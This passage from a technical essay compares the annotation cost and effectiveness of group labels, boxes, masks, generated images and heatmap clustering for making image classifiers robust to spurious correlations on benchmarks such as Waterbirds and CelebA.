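| Group label on every validation image | 1,199 | 20–40 minutes |
| Box on 1% of the training images | 48 | 6 minutes |
| Group label on 5% of the validation images | 60 | 1–2 minutes |

The ratios are more reliable than the hours, which leave out breaks, training and quality checks. Hand-drawn masks would take one person about two weeks, while group labels for the same images would take an afternoon at most. Group DRO also needs the validation labels, as does a mask method tuned by worst-group accuracy, but these add less than an hour to either.

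Liu and colleagues called group labels for a whole training set potentially "extremely expensive". That hardly applies to Waterbirds, but labelling CelebA's 162,770 training photographs would take 45 to 90 hours. Drawing boxes on a small sample of images costs less than any full set of group labels, so feature annotation is expensive only if the method needs precise masks or needs most images annotated.

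### Paying for rare examples

Most group labels go to majority images. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so finding 50 of them by labelling random images takes about 4,200 labels:

$$\frac{50}{0.012}\approx 4{,}200$$

At 1 second each, this takes 70 minutes. Drawing 50 masks takes 45 to 66 minutes, and a mask is informative on any image that shows the shortcut, even a common one. At this level of rarity, finding a minority example therefore takes about as long as drawing a mask. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the data, finding an example would take more than ten times as long.

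A developer can do better than searching at random, because the class labels already show which images contain waterbirds and a first network's mistakes narrow the search further. The last row below uses the errors that Just Train Twice (JTT) found on Waterbirds, which include about 49 waterbirds on land.

| Images to label | Share that are waterbirds on land | Labels needed to find about 50 |
|---|---|---|
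| Random images | 1.2% | 4,200 |
| Random waterbirds | 5% | 1,000 |
| Waterbirds that the first network misclassified | 26% | 190 |

The last search takes about three minutes. It finds only images that a network got wrong, which is fine for training, but a validation set built from them would make every similar network look worse than it is.

The Waterbirds benchmark understates how many labels it takes to find rare examples, because its validation set is balanced. Last-layer retraining uses the 133 images of waterbirds on land in that set, and finding them appears to take 1,199 labels. In data with the training set's proportions, finding 133 such images by random search would take about 11,000 labels, more than twice the size of the training set. CelebA's validation set has natural proportions, and finding its 182 blond men means checking the gender of all 3,056 blond people, which takes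 between 50 minutes and 1.7 hours.

However, a mask and a minority image may not help the network equally. When the spurious correlation was complete, a ResNet-50 trained with boxes on 48 images reached 56.1% worst-group accuracy. In a separate study, 40 pairs of images with swapped backgrounds brought worst-group accuracy to 83.9%. Forty outlines take 36 to 53 minutes to draw, plus the time to paste the birds onto new scenes, so creating minority images can be a good use of an annotator's time.

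### Fewer and coarser boxes

To test how many boxes a network needs, Rao and colleagues trained a B-cos network on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, with boxes on 1%, 10% or all of the training images. With boxes on 1% of the images (25 images), the share of positive attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score fell by 0.3. Boxes on 10% of the images gave very similar results to boxes on all of them.

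They also enlarged the boxes by 10%, 25% and 50% to imitate careless drawing. Networks trained with the Energy loss were almost unaffected, but those trained with the L₁ loss got steadily worse. The L₁ loss rewards attribution that fills the box, so a larger box trains the network to use more background.

Both experiments measured where the attribution fell and how well the network classified ordinary test images, but not worst-group accuracy. An enlarged box could do more harm when the shortcut is a lake, because the box then contains more water, which the network may use without a penalty. The VOC results show that a few rough boxes can change where a network's attribution falls, but a network with most of its attribution on the bird can still use enough of the background to misclassify it.

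Bearman and colleagues found something similar in image segmentation, where the network labels every pixel. For the same total annotation time, networks trained on many images with one click per object class were more accurate than those trained on a few fully outlined images. The result suggests using limited annotation time for many rough annotations before making exact ones, though classifiers that must ignore a shortcut may behave differently.

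### Fewer group labels

Group labels can also be spread over more images by training a second classifier to provide them. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, do this in a method called PG-DRO:

1. Label a small set of images by group.
2. Train a classifier on these images to recognise the shortcut, such as the background or the person's gender.
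3. Run it on the training set and record how probable each shortcut value is for each image.
4. Train the main network by group DRO, with each image divided between the groups according to these probabilities.

Let q be the probability that image i belongs to group g, which is zero for every group of the wrong class. The method minimises:

$$\max_g\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i q_{ig}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_i q_{ig}$$

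If the classifier gives a landbird's background a 70% chance of being land, the image counts as 0.7 of a landbird on land and 0.3 of a landbird on water. When every probability is 0 or 1, the formula becomes the size-adjusted group DRO objective of Sagawa and colleagues. Ghosal and Li argue that the fractions are useful in their own right, because some Waterbirds scenes contain both trees and water, and an annotator assigning a hard label has to pick one.

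The table gives worst-group accuracy when all, a tenth or a twentieth of the validation set has group labels. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) also trains a classifier to recognise the shortcut, but uses both labelled and unlabelled images.

| Dataset | Share of validation images with group labels | PG-DRO | SSA | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | All | 91.0% | 89.0% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | One tenth | 90.3% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
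| Waterbirds | One twentieth | 89.2% | 87.1% | 76.0% |
| CelebA | All | 90.0% | 89.8% | 81.1% |
| CelebA | One tenth | 90.6% | 90.0% | 81.1% |
| CelebA | One twentieth | 89.4% | 86.7% | 82.2% |

On CelebA, PG-DRO reached 89.4% with 988 group labels. Ghosal and Li give 88.7% for ordinary group DRO, which used 182,637 labels on the training and validation sets. The 0.7-point difference is about one photograph among the 180 blond men in the test set, so the two methods are effectively tied. But labelling takes about 16 to 33 minutes for PG-DRO and 51 to 101 hours for group DRO.

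So few labels are enough because the second classifier has to recognise gender, and even a small sample includes many men and women. About 43% of the people in the CelebA validation set are men, so a random sample of 988 contains more than 400 men, although only about nine of them are blond. Once the classifier can recognise men in general, it can find most of the blond men in the training set. But nine blond men are too few for choosing between similar models.

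On Waterbirds, the smallest sample contains about 60 images. PG-DRO's 89.2% is 1.5 points below fully labelled group DRO, which is impressive for a minute or two of labelling. The balanced validation set helps, because in a sample with the training proportions, a classifier could partly learn to recognise the bird instead of the background, and would then mislabel the minority images. Ghosal and Li sample the labelled images according to their frequency, which should reduce this problem but cannot make up for groups missing from the sample.

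Last-layer retraining needs fewer group labels than its original form used. LaBonte and colleagues varied the proportion of worst-group images in a retraining set of fixed size and found that a small proportion was enough for a substantial improvement. With balanced classes but no group labels, the method reached on average 94% of the worst-group accuracy of full last-layer retraining on two image and two text datasets, compared with 76% without class balancing.

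SELF, a method based on disagreements between two models, reportedly works with only 1% of the usual group labels for tuning. On Waterbirds this is at most 12 images, too few to tell a good model from a bad one, so the result is better read as evidence that SELF hardly depends on its settings.

The total number of images still matters. In Delzer and Bender's comparison, eight images per group were usually too few for last-layer retraining. But the network had already memorised those images, so the result doesn't show how many unseen images would be needed.

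### Group labels from generated images

Software can also supply the examples used to train a classifier to recognize the shortcut. In *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 50 pictures of land and 50 of water, with no birds. They passed these through a network trained by ERM and fitted a linear classifier to separate the land features from the water features. The classifier's weights give a direction for "land" in feature space, like the concept vectors in ClArC. The researchers then sorted the real training and validation images into two groups by how closely their features matched this direction, and ran group DRO with these groups.

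The inferred labels had an average precision of 76.3% and a recall of 83.9% on Waterbirds, and about 78% for both on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy was still 88.8% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, about one point below group DRO with true labels in the same comparison. Yang and colleagues also used the inferred groups to choose the model, so nobody labelled a real image by group at any stage.

Many wrong labels can do little damage if the inferred minority group still has a higher share of minority examples than the class as a whole. Suppose the classifier assigned the wrong gender to a fifth of the blond people in CelebA. The group it labeled as blond men would contain about 1,100 men and 4,600 women. Men would make up 20% of that group, compared with 6% of all the blond people, so giving the group more weight would still help them.

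The method is much more sensitive to the choice of prompt. The best prompts for Waterbirds used the knowledge that its land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests and its water scenes show oceans and lakes.

| Source of the example images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset itself | 89.3% | 87.2% |
| Prompts that closely match the dataset | 88.5% | 87.9% |
| Prompts that match it loosely | 80.1% | 87.2% |
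| Generic prompts | 53.1% | 75.6% |

Yang and colleagues' conclusion that developers need not choose the images meticulously holds for CelebA but not for Waterbirds, where loosely matching prompts lowered the score by eight points and generic ones brought it below ERM's 62.6%. Forty well-chosen images, however, were enough to compete with methods that use human group labels for tuning. A developer should therefore check the inferred labels by hand on a few hundred real images, which takes less than 15 minutes.

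### Group labels from heatmaps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) looks for the groups in the network's behaviour. It computes a heatmap for every image, links images with similar heatmaps in a graph, and uses the graph to embed each image in a low-dimensional space. Images that the network classifies for the same reason should form a cluster. A person then inspects the clusters and decides which ones reflect the shortcut.

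Delzer and Bender used SpRAy because they expected real developers to lack group labels. They could not obtain usable labels for four of their nine datasets: both versions of the blond-hair task, one version of the smiling task, and one version of Camelyon17. For the other five, the table shows how many images SpRAy put in each minority group and how many of those images belonged there.

| Dataset | Images put in a minority group | Share that belonged there |
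|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 9 | 100% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 11 | 82% |
| Follicles | 92 and 145 | 76% and 63% |

SpRAy worked well only on Squares, where the shortcut is the brightness of the whole background. Even there, standard clustering algorithms almost never found the right groups, probably because one group was about 50 times as large as the other. Delzer and Bender had to plot the images in two dimensions and draw the clusters by hand, after trying different network layers and plotting settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have found the same clusters.

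Wrong labels sometimes made the corrected network worse than the original. On asymmetric Camelyon17, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with true labels and 38.6% with SpRAy's, compared with 42.1% before correction. On the follicles, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. These are single runs, and other results improved with the worse labels. But the contrast with the generated images makes sense, because a method can tolerate many errors in a group of 1,387 blond men more easily than a few in a group of ten slides.

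SpRAy doesn't save much work on datasets this small, since labelling 1,000 images by hand takes 17 to 33 minutes if the shortcut is easy to see. Manual labelling does become impractical for much larger datasets, as Delzer and Bender point out, but a developer could label a sample of the images and use a classifier to label the rest, as in PG-DRO.

### Masks from software

Masks are slow to make when people trace every outline by hand. *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* used the four clicks annotators make to draw each box to start GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its background. Segmentation networks trained on the resulting outlines performed nearly as well as those trained on the same number of hand-drawn ones. Masks made this way would take about 7 seconds each, or nine hours for the whole Waterbirds training set instead of 72 to 105.

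Software can also make masks without any clicks. A colour rule produced the masks for ISIC, and GALS used CLIP to find the birds from a phrase. Someone still has to find the mistakes in these masks. If checking a mask takes as long as checking a box, about 9 seconds, reviewing all the Waterbirds masks would take 12 hours, longer than making them with four clicks each.

The kind of mistake in the masks matters as well as the number. Masks that miss random parts of the bird remove some useful information, which other images can make up for, but masks that regularly include the water around a duck leave the shortcut available in the images where it predicts the class. Such failures can carry over to the final classifier, as they did with GALS.

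### Knowing what to label

An annotator can outline a bird without knowing what the shortcut is, but someone has to identify the shortcut before anyone can assign group labels, draw masks of plasters or write prompts for an image generator.

Suppose a developer suspects 20 possible shortcuts but doesn't know which one matters. At 1 second per feature, as Bearman and colleagues assume for object classes, labelling them all takes 20 seconds per image, or 27 hours for the Waterbirds training set. A box around the bird takes 7 seconds however many shortcuts lie outside it, so boxes are faster than a complete set of group labels when there are more than seven candidate shortcuts in the background. Hand-drawn outlines become faster only when there are more candidates, somewhere between 54 and 79.

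Examining a sample first would take less work. Checking 20 features on 200 images takes a little over an hour and would reveal any strong correlation between those features and the class, but it would miss correlations with features not on the list.

SpRAy may be more useful for extending that list than for labelling images. When Delzer and Bender looked for gender in the blond-hair task, the images often clustered by background colour instead. In Camelyon17, SpRAy picked out slides with a black bar across part of the image, which occurred in only one class. Nobody had planned either correlation, and the datasets had no labels for testing how much harm these correlations did.
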